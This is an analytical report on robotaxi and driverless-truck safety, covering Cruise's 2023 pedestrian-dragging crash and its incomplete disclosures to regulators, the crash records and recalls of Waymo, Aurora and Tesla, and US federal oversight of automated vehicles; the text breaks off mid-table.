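Cruise learned about the dragging within hours. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired, interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents for the report Cruise filed. At 3:45 a.m. on October 3, an engineer told colleagues in an online channel that the car had moved after the impact, apparently with the woman underneath. Senior leaders discussed this at 6:45 a.m. and decided not to correct Cruise's public statement. Cruise's press team was still telling reporters well into the afternoon that the taxi had stopped immediately after hitting her. The video the team showed them ended at the moment of impact.

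That morning Cruise staff prepared for a call with NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. According to notes from the preparation, a company lawyer called the car's movement after the impact the "biggest issue". On the call, the staff relied on a 45-second video to show this movement, but the video kept freezing or going blank because of an employee's home internet connection, and nobody mentioned the dragging. Nobody explained it to the DMV an hour later either, and DMV officials said they never saw that part of the video. That afternoon Cruise showed the video without technical problems to city officials, who noticed the movement and asked about it.

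Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the same day. But its one-day and ten-day written reports to the agency left out the dragging, although the agency required a description of what happened after the crash. Cruise included the dragging in its 30-day report, after GM urged it to.

The DMV's director already had an appointment at Cruise's offices on October 3 to discuss a larger fleet in San Francisco, and he kept it after the crash. Shortly after that meeting, engineering and safety staff asked whether Cruise should ground its cars until it had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided that the data didn't justify it, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". On October 23, a Cruise executive was still trying to find out why the DMV had not responded to the request to expand. Cruise therefore had a commercial reason to play down the dragging. However, in the messages that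 Quinn Emanuel quotes, executives mostly worry about headlines and don't give revenue as a reason for keeping quiet.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, citing the danger to pedestrians and the company's failure to disclose the dragging. Earlier that day, Barra had promoted Cruise's expansion plans to financial analysts. Cruise soon stopped driverless service across the country (Hull and Welch, 2023, *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*). It then recalled 950 vehicles for a software change and laid off 24% of its staff.

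Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead them. Its best argument is that Cruise was unlikely to give one agency the full video while trying to hide the same facts from another. But two employees heard second-hand that colleagues were relieved the DMV hadn't noticed the dragging. That relief shows that some staff knew the DMV had missed something important and didn't tell it, though it doesn't prove a plan to mislead the agency.

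In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, Smith (2024) points out that GM was also Quinn Emanuel's client, and that the firm's report describes Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's. He also argues that Cruise misled the public and that at some point this became intentional. Quinn Emanuel didn't interview the regulators or review Cruise's safety processes, so its findings can't establish whether Vogt weakened the launch reviews.

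In November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a federal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office. Prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years if Cruise paid a fine and introduced a safety compliance programme. The admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion, even though the charge concerned the written report and the lawyers had concentrated on the meetings. It is stronger evidence than a preliminary finding by lawyers working for Cruise and its owner, although a company may admit to a charge partly to avoid a trial.

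### The fines and the closure

Cruise paid $500,000 to settle the criminal charge. It had already agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for failing to report the crash fully (Chapman, 2024, *NHTSA*). California's utilities commission fined it $112,500 after Cruise first offered $75,000 (SFist, 2024). Cruise settled with the injured woman for between $8 million and $12 million. The right-hand column below shows how long GM took to invest each amount in Cruise at its 2022 rate of about $2 billion a year.

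| Payment | Amount | Equivalent in GM's spending |
|---|---|---|
| State utilities commission | $112,500 | 30 minutes |
| Federal criminal fine | $500,000 | 2 hours |
| NHTSA penalty | $1.5 million | 7 hours |
| Settlement with the woman | $8 million to $12 million | 1.5 to 2 days |

The three fines came to $2.1 million, or about 0.02% of the more than $10 billion GM had put into Cruise. Penalties of that size could hardly influence a decision about when to launch. Losing the permit was far more expensive, because it stopped the business while Waymo kept growing. GM cut Cruise's annual budget by $1 billion and in December 2024 stopped funding the taxi service. GM cited long development times and high costs, according to The Robot Report. Both problems existed before the crash, so it may have hastened a decision GM would have reached anyway.

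Cruise's end is only partial evidence that the market punishes companies for launching too early. Koopman argues that the DMV suspended the permits more because it felt misled than because of the crash. If so, a company that launched just as early but reported the dragging promptly might have kept its permits.

### Whether a stricter review would have caught the fault

Cruise stressed that a hit-and-run driver struck the woman first, and police found that driver most at fault. That collision put her in the taxi's lane, but it doesn't explain why the taxi dragged her. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

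The dragging is harder to connect to the softened launch reviews. The one lapse the insiders described in detail was driving through caution tape, which is unrelated to what a car does after hitting someone. Neither Bloomberg nor Mathews lists the dozen measures, so one may have covered behaviour after a crash, but there is no evidence that it did or that Vogt relaxed it.

A safety measure based on past driving would probably not have stopped the expansion. The crash was the first time a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles. If such injuries happen once every five million miles on average, a fleet has an 82% chance of driving a million miles without one, and so of meeting even a strict limit on the injury rate. The dragging was rarer still, because it also required the software to mistake a frontal impact for a side impact.

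A safety case would have had a better chance of exposing the fault. It would have had to include the claim that a car never moves after a collision while someone is underneath it. To support that claim, engineers would have had to explain how the car would detect a person there, and they could have tested the answer on a closed track with a dummy. They didn't need to foresee a woman thrown from a Nissan, a sequence of events that Cruise staff called an "insane hypothetical", because a person can end up under a car in many ways. The question looks more obvious in hindsight than it was, since a car in a city faces thousands of possible hazards. But once Cruise knew about the problem, it took only a month to develop a software update that it said would have kept the car stationary.

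A stricter review could also have prevented the dragging by keeping a safety driver in the car, even if it had missed the fault. Koopman argues that a person on board could have stopped the dragging and might have braked before the taxi hit the pedestrian. A smaller fleet would also have reduced the risk. If Cruise's cars had driven half as many miles, they would have had about half the chance of meeting such a situation in any given month, even with the same software.

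There is stronger evidence that growth targets weakened the reviews than that weaker reviews caused this crash. The targets are well documented, and insiders connect them to Vogt's decisions. But nobody has shown that the original dozen measures would have detected the fault, so the main link between the targets and the crash is the number of driverless cars on the road.

In 2024 Cruise gave its new chief safety officer, Steve Kenner, a veto over every step of a rollout, including putting manually driven cars on the street. The chief executive could no longer waive a measure rated red alone, but Cruise still had to choose the right measures. Cruise resumed testing in Phoenix that spring with safety drivers, but GM closed the taxi business before Cruise returned to paid driverless service.

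## Removing the human driver at Waymo, Aurora and Tesla

A company that takes the safety driver out of a vehicle needs evidence that the system can handle trouble alone. Waymo, Aurora and Tesla have each removed the driver, all later than they first announced.

| | Waymo | Aurora | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service | Taxis in the Phoenix suburbs | Trucks between Dallas and Houston | Taxis in Austin |
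| Date first announced | End of 2018 | Late 2023 | 2020 |
| First opened without a driver | October 2020 | Late April 2025 | January 2026 |
| Earlier miles with a person on board | About 6 million in that area | About 3 million | About 800,000 in the taxi service |
| Main source of money | Alphabet and outside investors | Share sales | Tesla's car business |

These delays suggest that a promised date does not force a company to remove the driver. Waymo started a paid taxi service in December 2018, but with safety drivers in the cars, and Tesla did much the same in June 2025. A company can thus meet the date it promised investors while postponing the step that depends most on safety evidence.

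Tesla's total in the table is the smallest, but its customers had also driven billions of miles supervising similar software. Those miles help Tesla find faults but are weaker evidence of how safely the software drives without supervision, because the owners prevented some crashes. No state regulator had to approve the evidence before any of the three launches, so the decision to launch rested mainly with the companies and their partners.

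### Waymo's release criteria

Waymo set out its method for building a safety case in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò and colleagues, 2023). The top claim is that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The supporting argument separately covers the car's equipment, its behaviour in traffic, and operations such as remote assistance. Waymo's *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025) lists twelve criteria for approving a new software release, including the predicted risk of collisions, compliance with traffic rules, and how often the cars hold up other traffic.

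Before a release, staff review the evidence on each criterion, and Waymo's own managers decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Waymo also enters new cities in stages, with closed-course trials before it drives on public roads, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

Waymo's papers describe the criteria but not the completed safety case or the numerical thresholds. Outsiders can therefore judge whether the criteria are sensible, but not whether a particular release met them. Cruise also had about a dozen measures, and insiders say its chief executive relaxed them. Publishing the criteria makes it harder for Waymo to drop one unnoticed, but the company could still relax an unpublished threshold without outsiders knowing.

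### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes far more evidence about its results than about its internal decisions. In its June update, Waymo (2026) compared more than 220 million driverless miles, driven through March 2026, with human driving in the same areas. About 90% of the miles were in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, and the rest were in Austin and Atlanta.

In the table below, the count of 47 avoided crashes in the most serious category comes from Waymo's data hub. *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) provides the other two counts. It gives 45 for the most serious category, which hardly changes the result. The last two columns are calculated from the others, assuming that crashes occur independently at a constant rate.

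| Outcome | Reduction | Crashes avoided | Crashes Waymo had | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 94% | 47 | About 3 | 82% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed | 82% | 306 | About 67 | 77% to 86% |
| Any reported injury | 82% | 707 | About 155 | 79% to 85% |

The 94% figure is the least precise because it rests on about three crashes, but even the low end of its interval is a large improvement. The intervals account only for chance variation in Waymo's own crashes, and the human benchmark may also be wrong.

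To build that benchmark, Waymo's researchers divide the crashes that police recorded in each area by the miles people drove there. They give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars drive most. They also raise the count of injury crashes for human drivers, because people don't report every crash to the police, whereas Waymo has to report even minor ones to NHTSA. NHTSA estimates that about a third of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

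Waymo chose the method and did the analysis, but the smaller comparison by IIHS, which insurers fund, supports the general finding. Quartz (2026) reports that the research behind Waymo's figures has passed peer review and includes work with the reinsurer Swiss Re. It also reports analysts' objections that the cars drive only on city roads Waymo has already mapped and that catastrophic crashes are too rare for firm conclusions. The second objection is clearly right about deaths, since at the current US rate human drivers would cause only about two in 220 million miles.

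Tech Brew (2026) quotes David Zipper, a senior fellow at the MIT Mobility Initiative, as saying that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent human-driven one. That is fair for robotaxis in general, since most operators have driven little, but it seems too cautious for Waymo's injury crashes. The human benchmark would have to be wrong by a factor of five to erase the difference between Waymo and human drivers.

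A more serious limitation is that Waymo uses human benchmarks for surface streets, so the results provide little evidence about its freeway driving. The results also count only crashes, so they exclude cases where a car breaks a rule meant to protect children but doesn't hit anyone.

### Stopped school buses

Drivers have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights because children may be crossing in front of it. According to NHTSA, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for such a bus in the autumn of 2025, then drove around it, passing close to students getting off. The agency opened an investigation that October.

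Austin's school district documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly and then set off while a student was still crossing, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The district asked Waymo not to drive when students usually travel to and from school, and NHTSA wrote to ask whether the company would comply. Waymo refused to suspend service because it believed its recent software fixes were sufficient, Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports.

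Lost fares are a weak explanation for this refusal. Waymo had about 200 cars in Austin out of roughly 2,500 nationwide. If the request covered three hours a day, complying would have taken away about 1% of the fleet's hours. Waymo may have worried more about other districts making the same request, but no document shows this.

In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for the fault. It reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that cars that had stopped for a school bus would sometimes proceed while the bus's lights were still on or its stop arm was still out. In describing the defect, Waymo mentions features it had designed to keep its cars from obstructing buses. This suggests that a rule for keeping traffic moving interfered with a rule for protecting children, much as Cruise's rule for clearing the lane proved dangerous after a crash.

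Waymo said it had finished updating the cars on November 17, 2025. On January 12, 2026, one of them stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) adds that five other vehicles passed the bus. Human drivers break this rule too, but this car had correctly stopped and requested help, and the worker's answer made it less safe. A safety case that covers only the software would miss the risk of such errors by remote workers.

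On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. It had found that most of the violations it knew about happened after the fix. The fix may still have helped, because Waymo's weekly mileage roughly doubled between October 2025 and the spring of 2026, and the period after the fix was longer. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing. Still, Waymo had refused to suspend service because it believed it had fixed the problem, and the January incident showed that it had not.

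Two federal agencies are also investigating a January 23, 2026 collision near an elementary school in Santa Monica. According to NHTSA, a Waymo hit a child who ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV, causing minor injuries. An alert human driver might have hit the child too, so the collision alone doesn't show a defect. The investigators will have to judge whether the car was driving cautiously enough for a street with children, a crossing guard and parked cars blocking the view.

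### Closed freeway lanes

On May 18, 2026, Waymo's cars drove into active freeway construction zones, and the company stopped freeway rides that month. In June it recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). It began returning to freeways in late July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*).

On November 5, three Waymos entered a construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another appeared to try to get past highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. The California DMV then imposed the freeway ban described earlier. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, the DMV had already tried restrictions and corrective measures after the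 May incidents, and will lift the ban only when Waymo shows that its fix works.

Waymo's nationwide pause on freeway driving affected five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company filed two more recalls on November 19, covering all 4,488 of its vehicles.

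One recall concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo reported no resulting collisions or injuries and was still working on a remedy in late November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The other concerns police officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's signal and then had its view of the officer briefly blocked. Waymo finished the update for this recall on November 6.

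The episode shows how much depends on whether a public body has the authority to order a company to stop. Waymo kept driving in Austin, where the school district could only ask it to stop, but its cars left the freeways in California, where the state could order them off.

### Waymo's growth plans

Waymo has little risk of running out of money. It is owned by Alphabet, and it has raised $16 billion from investors and borrowed $5 billion from lenders including PIMCO and Blackstone, according to Reuters' *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* (2026). The pressure on Waymo comes from the growth this money is meant to pay for. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reported on October 19 that the company wanted 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, up from about 4,000. Reuters also reports a target of 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would have required adding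 almost 400 cars a week.

A larger fleet runs into rare faults more often, even if the software gets no worse. A fault that appears once in 20 million miles shows up about every five weeks in a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, and about every week in a fleet five times as large. As its fleet grows, a company therefore has less time to repair each fault before the next incident.

Nobody has produced evidence that the fleet targets influenced Waymo's decision to return to freeways in July. The targets became public three months later, and Waymo doesn't always meet its plans. In February it operated in six metropolitan areas and planned to add 20 cities during the year, but by mid-November it was in 15 altogether. The stronger criticism is that Waymo returned to freeways with a fix that didn't work, which would be a failure of its readiness review whatever the motive.

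### Aurora and the truck maker's request

Aurora's published safety-case framework has five main claims. Its trucks must be proficient in normal driving, fail-safe when something breaks, and resilient against misuse and unavoidable events. The company must also keep improving them and be trustworthy. A few gaps in the safety case remained in October 2024, when Aurora postponed its driverless launch to April 2025.

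On May 1, 2025, Aurora announced that it had closed its safety case and started hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the driver's seat. Its trucks had covered about 1,200 miles that way. Aurora finished within days of a date set six months earlier. This could reflect good planning, since Aurora knew in October which gaps remained, or it could mean that managers accepted weaker evidence as the date approached. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because Aurora has not published the evidence it used to close the last few claims.

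Two weeks later, Aurora disclosed that an observer would sit in the driver's seat after all. PACCAR, which makes the trucks, had asked for this because they contained some prototype parts. Aurora replied that its safety case, with nearly 10,000 requirements and 2.7 million tests, showed that the truck didn't need an observer. It agreed anyway and said the observer would not drive.

Unlike Aurora, PACCAR gained little from an empty driver's seat (the benefit B in the launch model), but a crash in one of its trucks could have damaged a business that sells tens of thousands of them. It could also insist on its request because Aurora needed its trucks. The request shows that two companies that knew the truck well disagreed about whether the evidence was enough, and that the one with less to gain from the launch was more cautious, though it doesn't prove that the safety case was wrong.

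By January 2026 Aurora had extended its routes west to Phoenix and had reported about 250,000 driverless miles with no collision that it attributed to its system. This is a good start, but a fleet that had injury crashes at the average human rate would have an 82% chance of driving that far without one. Aurora also told investors that it would begin running trucks from another manufacturer, International, without an observer in the second quarter of 2026.

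Aurora's financial targets for 2026 were much more demanding. It had to grow tenfold in six months to reach the revenue it planned for December. A delay to this expansion would be harder to explain to investors than the delay to the first driverless truck, even though each additional route needs its own evidence of safety.

### Tesla's announced dates

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors in January 2025 that the company would start a paid service without supervision in Austin that June. The service opened on June 22 with about a dozen cars, but each had a human safety monitor, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026).

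Videos from the first days showed cars making mistakes such as heading into the wrong lane. NHTSA asked Tesla for information but said, in a statement reproduced in Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025), that it doesn't approve vehicle systems in advance. Keeping the monitors was therefore Tesla's choice, and the videos suggest it was sensible.

In October 2025 Musk said he expected Tesla's cars to run without monitors in large parts of Austin by the end of the year. He announced the first rides without them on January 22, 2026, six days before Tesla reported its quarterly results. Electrek (2026) reported that in March only one unsupervised car at a time was running, in a small part of the city.

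Starting with one car limits the harm while a company learns, as a cautious engineer would recommend. One car was also enough to let Musk tell investors that the monitors were coming out. Either reason, or both, could explain why Tesla started so small, and the timing is consistent with each.

In November 2025 Tesla shareholders approved a pay plan that could give Musk about 424 million shares over ten years. He earns them in 12 steps, each of which requires Tesla to reach both a market value target and an operational or profit target. One of the operational targets is a million robotaxis in commercial operation, but none of the plan's targets measures safety.

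The board proposed Musk's pay plan in September 2025, so the plan can't explain the launch that June. It also gives Musk little direct reason to hurry the first cars in one city, since even 1,000 cars would be only 0.1% of the million-car target. The plan's market-value targets, which start at $2 trillion, may matter more. Tesla has plenty of cash, but its share price depends on investors expecting success in businesses that barely exist yet. When Tesla removes the monitor from even one car, investors may see that as evidence that those businesses will succeed.

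Tesla has missed many of its target dates, often by years. In 2019 Musk predicted more than a million robotaxis by the end of 2020. In July 2025 he said Tesla's robotaxi service might reach half the US population by December. If investors tolerate these misses, a late launch hurts Tesla less than it would hurt a start-up with enough money for only one more year.

### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla has not published release criteria comparable to Waymo's. Its public argument is based on mileage and on its claim that cameras are enough without laser sensors or detailed maps. In July 2026 its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, told investors that unsupervised cars had driven 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents", according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*.

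According to Live in the Future's *Tesla’s Robotaxi Drove 380,000 Miles With Zero Incidents*, a human driver would have had about a 35% chance of driving that far without a notable incident, assuming one relevant crash about every 360,000 miles. That rate is uncertain because Tesla didn't define "notable". By early September the company claimed one million unsupervised miles, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab hits the road as Robotaxi fleet reaches 'one million miles'*. If those miles were also free of notable incidents, a human driver's chance of matching the record would fall to about 6%. That would be much better evidence, but only for whatever kind of incident Tesla had in mind.

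The crash reports from the monitored cars look much worse. Tesla reported 14 crashes in Austin in about eight months, and EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) estimates the average distance between them at 57,000 miles. Tesla's figure for a typical driver is one minor collision every 229,000 miles. Because there were only 14 crashes, the true average for the robotaxis could be anywhere from about 34,000 to 105,000 miles. Even the upper figure is less than half the typical driver's distance.

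This comparison also has problems. A federal order makes Tesla disclose many small crashes that a human driver might never report, and other drivers caused some of the 14 crashes. But a human monitor was on board for almost all of those miles and may have prevented other crashes. The figures give reason to doubt that the monitored cars were safer than human drivers, but they don't reliably measure how much worse the cars were.

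Tesla withheld its descriptions of what happened as confidential business information, so readers of the reports couldn't check who was at fault. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) found in February that no other operator withheld all of its descriptions. More detail seems to have become available by May, when BASENOR's *Tesla Robotaxi Austin Safety Record* counted 17 events, one of which sent someone to hospital, and attributed many to other drivers. BASENOR sells accessories to Tesla owners, so its encouraging reading of the record calls for some caution.

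Tesla also publishes figures for customers who supervise its software in their own cars. These customers drive about 5 million miles between major collisions and 1.5 million between minor ones, according to *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data* (O'Kane, 2025). Those figures measure the driver and the software together, so they can't show how safe the software is alone. The three fatal crashes reported in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) can't show this either, because they involved driver assistance and not the robotaxi service.

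### The Cybercab and the same-day audit

Tesla first used the Model Y, which a person could still drive if it became stranded. The Cybercab has two seats and no steering wheel or pedals. *Elon Musk's Driverless Cybercab Finally Hits Public Roads* (Curry, 2026) reports that it was already testing on public roads in Austin by July 1, 2026. Paid service began there on September 3.

The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's certification that the car met all applicable federal safety standards. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency wants to examine the process and technical data behind the certification, including how far it depended on deciding that some standards don't apply to a car without manual controls. The audit covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and is not a finding that Tesla broke any rule. It does not assess how well the software drives.

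Soon afterwards, on September 23, NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petitioner supplied links to three videos and reported no crashes or injuries, according to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). The agency began evaluating the petition on October 9. It had not decided whether to open a full investigation when Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) reported on the petition four days later. Three videos can show that speeding happened but not how often, which Tesla's logs could quickly establish.

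On December 3, 2026, Musk told shareholders that Tesla would sell a few Cybercabs that month, although the software that would let an owner recover a stuck car was not finished, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). Tesla's staff move stuck cars remotely in the taxi service and could do the same for a handful of private owners, so the missing software may cause little trouble at first. It would matter much more if sales grew in 2027, as Musk expects, before the software was ready.

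### Why the three records can't be ranked

Waymo has published by far the strongest safety evidence, but it doesn't show how safe Tesla's and Aurora's systems are. The three fleets do different work on different roads, and the public knows much more about some than others.

| | Waymo | Aurora | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet | 4,488 cars in November 2026 | Target of 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026 | About 1,000 vehicles, by NHTSA's estimate |
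| Driverless miles | 220 million by March 2026 | 250,000 by January 2026 | 1 million by September 2026 |
| Roads | Mostly city streets | Mostly long-distance highways | Parts of a few cities |
| Crash descriptions | Public | Public | Withheld until at least March 2026 |

The zero-failure test requires 3.9 million miles for reported injuries. Waymo has driven more than 50 times that distance, enough to compare its injury rate directly with that of human drivers even though it has had crashes. Tesla's driverless total is about a quarter of the required distance, and Aurora's was about a sixteenth. Those distances are too short to tell from injury records whether either company is much safer than human drivers or somewhat more dangerous.

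The number of investigations isn't a good way to rank Waymo, Aurora and Tesla on safety. Waymo's driverless cars pass far more school buses and roadworks than any other company's, so they have more chances to make mistakes that someone films. Its crash reports are also easier to examine. If regulators and the public judged companies by known faults, they would reward those that drive little and disclose less.

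A fairer comparison for Tesla would need crash descriptions and mileage for each city, with monitored and unsupervised driving counted separately. Aurora's trucks would need to be compared with experienced truck drivers on the same highways, because figures for ordinary cars include city traffic that the trucks mostly avoid.

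## Standards, approval and liability for driverless vehicles

Waymo, Aurora and Tesla could each decide when to remove the driver because no US federal agency tests how well a car's software drives. A government can require evidence of safety before it permits a launch, or it can wait and rely on crash reports, recalls and lawsuits. The US federal government mostly waits, while California, Britain and China ask for more evidence in advance.

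### Self-certification covers the equipment

Federal safety standards cover equipment such as brakes, mirrors and airbags. Under self-certification, the maker declares that a vehicle meets them and sells it without prior approval. NHTSA can test the vehicle later and order a recall. The agency credits its standards with saving 865,706 lives between 1968 and 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026).

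Self-certification works well when the maker and the regulator can run the same test, such as crashing a car into a barrier and measuring the forces on a dummy. But no federal standard describes what a car should do when a pedestrian crosses outside a crosswalk. A maker therefore has nothing to certify about the software that replaces the driver.

A robotaxi with an unused steering wheel can meet every standard, while one with better software but no brake pedal may need an exemption, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. NHTSA had granted only one such exemption by June 2026. Amazon's Zoox got another that summer, according to Techdirt writer Bode. Tesla instead certified that its Cybercab meets the standards, and NHTSA is auditing that decision. The agency has also proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for driverless cars, which would make them easier to launch without adding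 any check on how they drive.

NHTSA plans to define "behavioral competencies" for driverless cars, with tests to measure them. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, wants to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029 (Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026)). He wants the tests to be objective, so that a maker can know for certain whether its car passes. But engineers can tune software to pass a fixed test. For example, a car might always stop for a child-sized dummy that steps out at a set distance, but fail to detect a real child who is crouching.

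The 2029 target also looks optimistic. In December 2020 NHTSA asked for comments on a safety framework for automated driving, and it was still analysing them in July 2026. Its only final rule on automated vehicles so far deals with protecting occupants in a crash. Its staff fell from 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026, according to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026). By 2022 the agency had finished six of 22 rules that Congress ordered between 2012 and 2015, and all six were late.

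### What became of the NTSB's recommendations

After investigating Uber's crash in Tempe, the NTSB (2019) asked NHTSA to make every company that tests automated vehicles on public roads submit a safety self-assessment. It also asked NHTSA to evaluate whether each assessment included suitable safeguards, such as monitoring of the safety driver. Companies had been able to publish them voluntarily since 2017, but one NTSB investigator said they often amounted to "marketing brochures", according to NACTO's *NTSB Finds Inadequate Safeguards in Place for Self-Driving Vehicle Testing Across U.S*.

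The NTSB can only make recommendations. The Department of Transportation, which includes NHTSA, must answer them in writing but doesn't have to follow them. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Senate Committee Looks at Federal Roles in AV Safety* explains that the department must also weigh the costs and benefits of a new safety rule, which the NTSB doesn't have to do for its recommendations.

In March 2020, NHTSA (2020) declined to make the reports mandatory, saying that developers had not agreed on how to evaluate such information and that voluntary disclosure was the "best and quickest way" to advance transparency and safety. It asked the NTSB to record this response as acceptable, but the NTSB (2021) recorded it as unacceptable and complained that voluntary guidance let companies define safety for themselves.

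NHTSA had a point, because an official review without an agreed standard could make a weak document look government-approved. But even without a theory of safe driving, a reviewer could have asked Uber some questions, such as who checked the footage of its safety drivers and how often.

The NTSB's letter gives another example, a driverless shuttle in Las Vegas whose operator had told NHTSA that a trained attendant would always be positioned to take control if necessary. When the shuttle had a minor crash on its first day in 2017, the attendant could not easily reach the manual controller. An inspection before the first trip could have revealed this in a few minutes.

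By July 2026, 35 companies had provided self-assessments, and the public could read 26 of them. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* describes the voluntary reports as having "very limited benefit". It gives closing dates for several other recommendations but none for these two.

### Crash reports and the 2025 changes

NHTSA's main source of information after launch is the crash reports that companies must file under a standing order it issued in 2021. The order covers crashes in which the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025. Companies have five days to report a crash in which someone is killed or taken to hospital, an airbag goes off, or a pedestrian or cyclist is hit. For driverless systems, the same deadline applies if a vehicle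 has to be towed away, and companies must also report many less serious crashes monthly.

The previous version required a first report of the most serious crashes within one day (Mayer Brown, 2025). The extra four days probably matter little, since Cruise had ten days for its second report and still left out the dragging. They may even help an honest company report more accurately.

The confidentiality rules matter more because they let a company ask NHTSA to withhold the three items an outsider would most need to judge whether the software was at fault: the software version, whether the car was inside its operating domain, and the written description of the crash. Tesla used this provision for its robotaxis.

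The order also covers only physical impacts. A company doesn't have to report a car that passes a stopped school bus without touching anyone, and in Austin the school district documented such violations by Waymo's cars. The order doesn't require companies to report mileage, so the reports alone can't show a company's crash rate per mile.

A company that fails to report faces penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. At the full daily rate, the penalty for one missing report would take almost 14 years to reach that maximum. The order expires in 2028 unless NHTSA renews it or replaces it with a permanent rule, which the agency is drafting.

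### The bills of 2026

Two bills in Congress would have made safety cases a federal requirement. The SELF DRIVE Act would require makers of automated vehicles to develop a safety case and make it available to regulators, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. But Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety told a hearing that makers would not have to submit the safety case routinely, Smart Cities Dive reported. In his written testimony, Brooks (2026) objected that companies could deploy commercially without "even minimal safety evaluation by federal authorities".

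Under commercial pressure, it matters whether a company must submit its safety case or only keep one. A gap in the safety case can delay a launch if a regulator will read it beforehand, but if the regulator may ask for it only after a crash, managers can launch with the gap and hope to close it in time.

The bill would also override state restrictions, according to Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills*. A House subcommittee approved it 12 to 11 in February 2026, but it went no further.

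The BUILD America 250 Act, a large transport funding bill, had much broader support. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) reports a committee vote of 62 to 2 in May. The bill would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a standard requiring makers of driverless trucks to show, through a safety case, that a truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. An advisory committee would consider limits on how many trucks one remote worker may be responsible for. Aurora has told investors that its profits depend on this ratio.

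Despite that headline, the full House never voted on the bill. In November, a vote was unlikely before the new Congress meets in January 2027, according to Davis (2026) in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*. Both bills would then lapse. Rick Larsen, the Democrat expected to lead the transport committee, wants to use BUILD as the starting point for a new bill, so the truck provisions may return.

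### What the technical standards ask for

Engineers have written detailed standards for the work that federal law leaves open. Four of them matter most for driverless vehicles.

| Standard | What it asks for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
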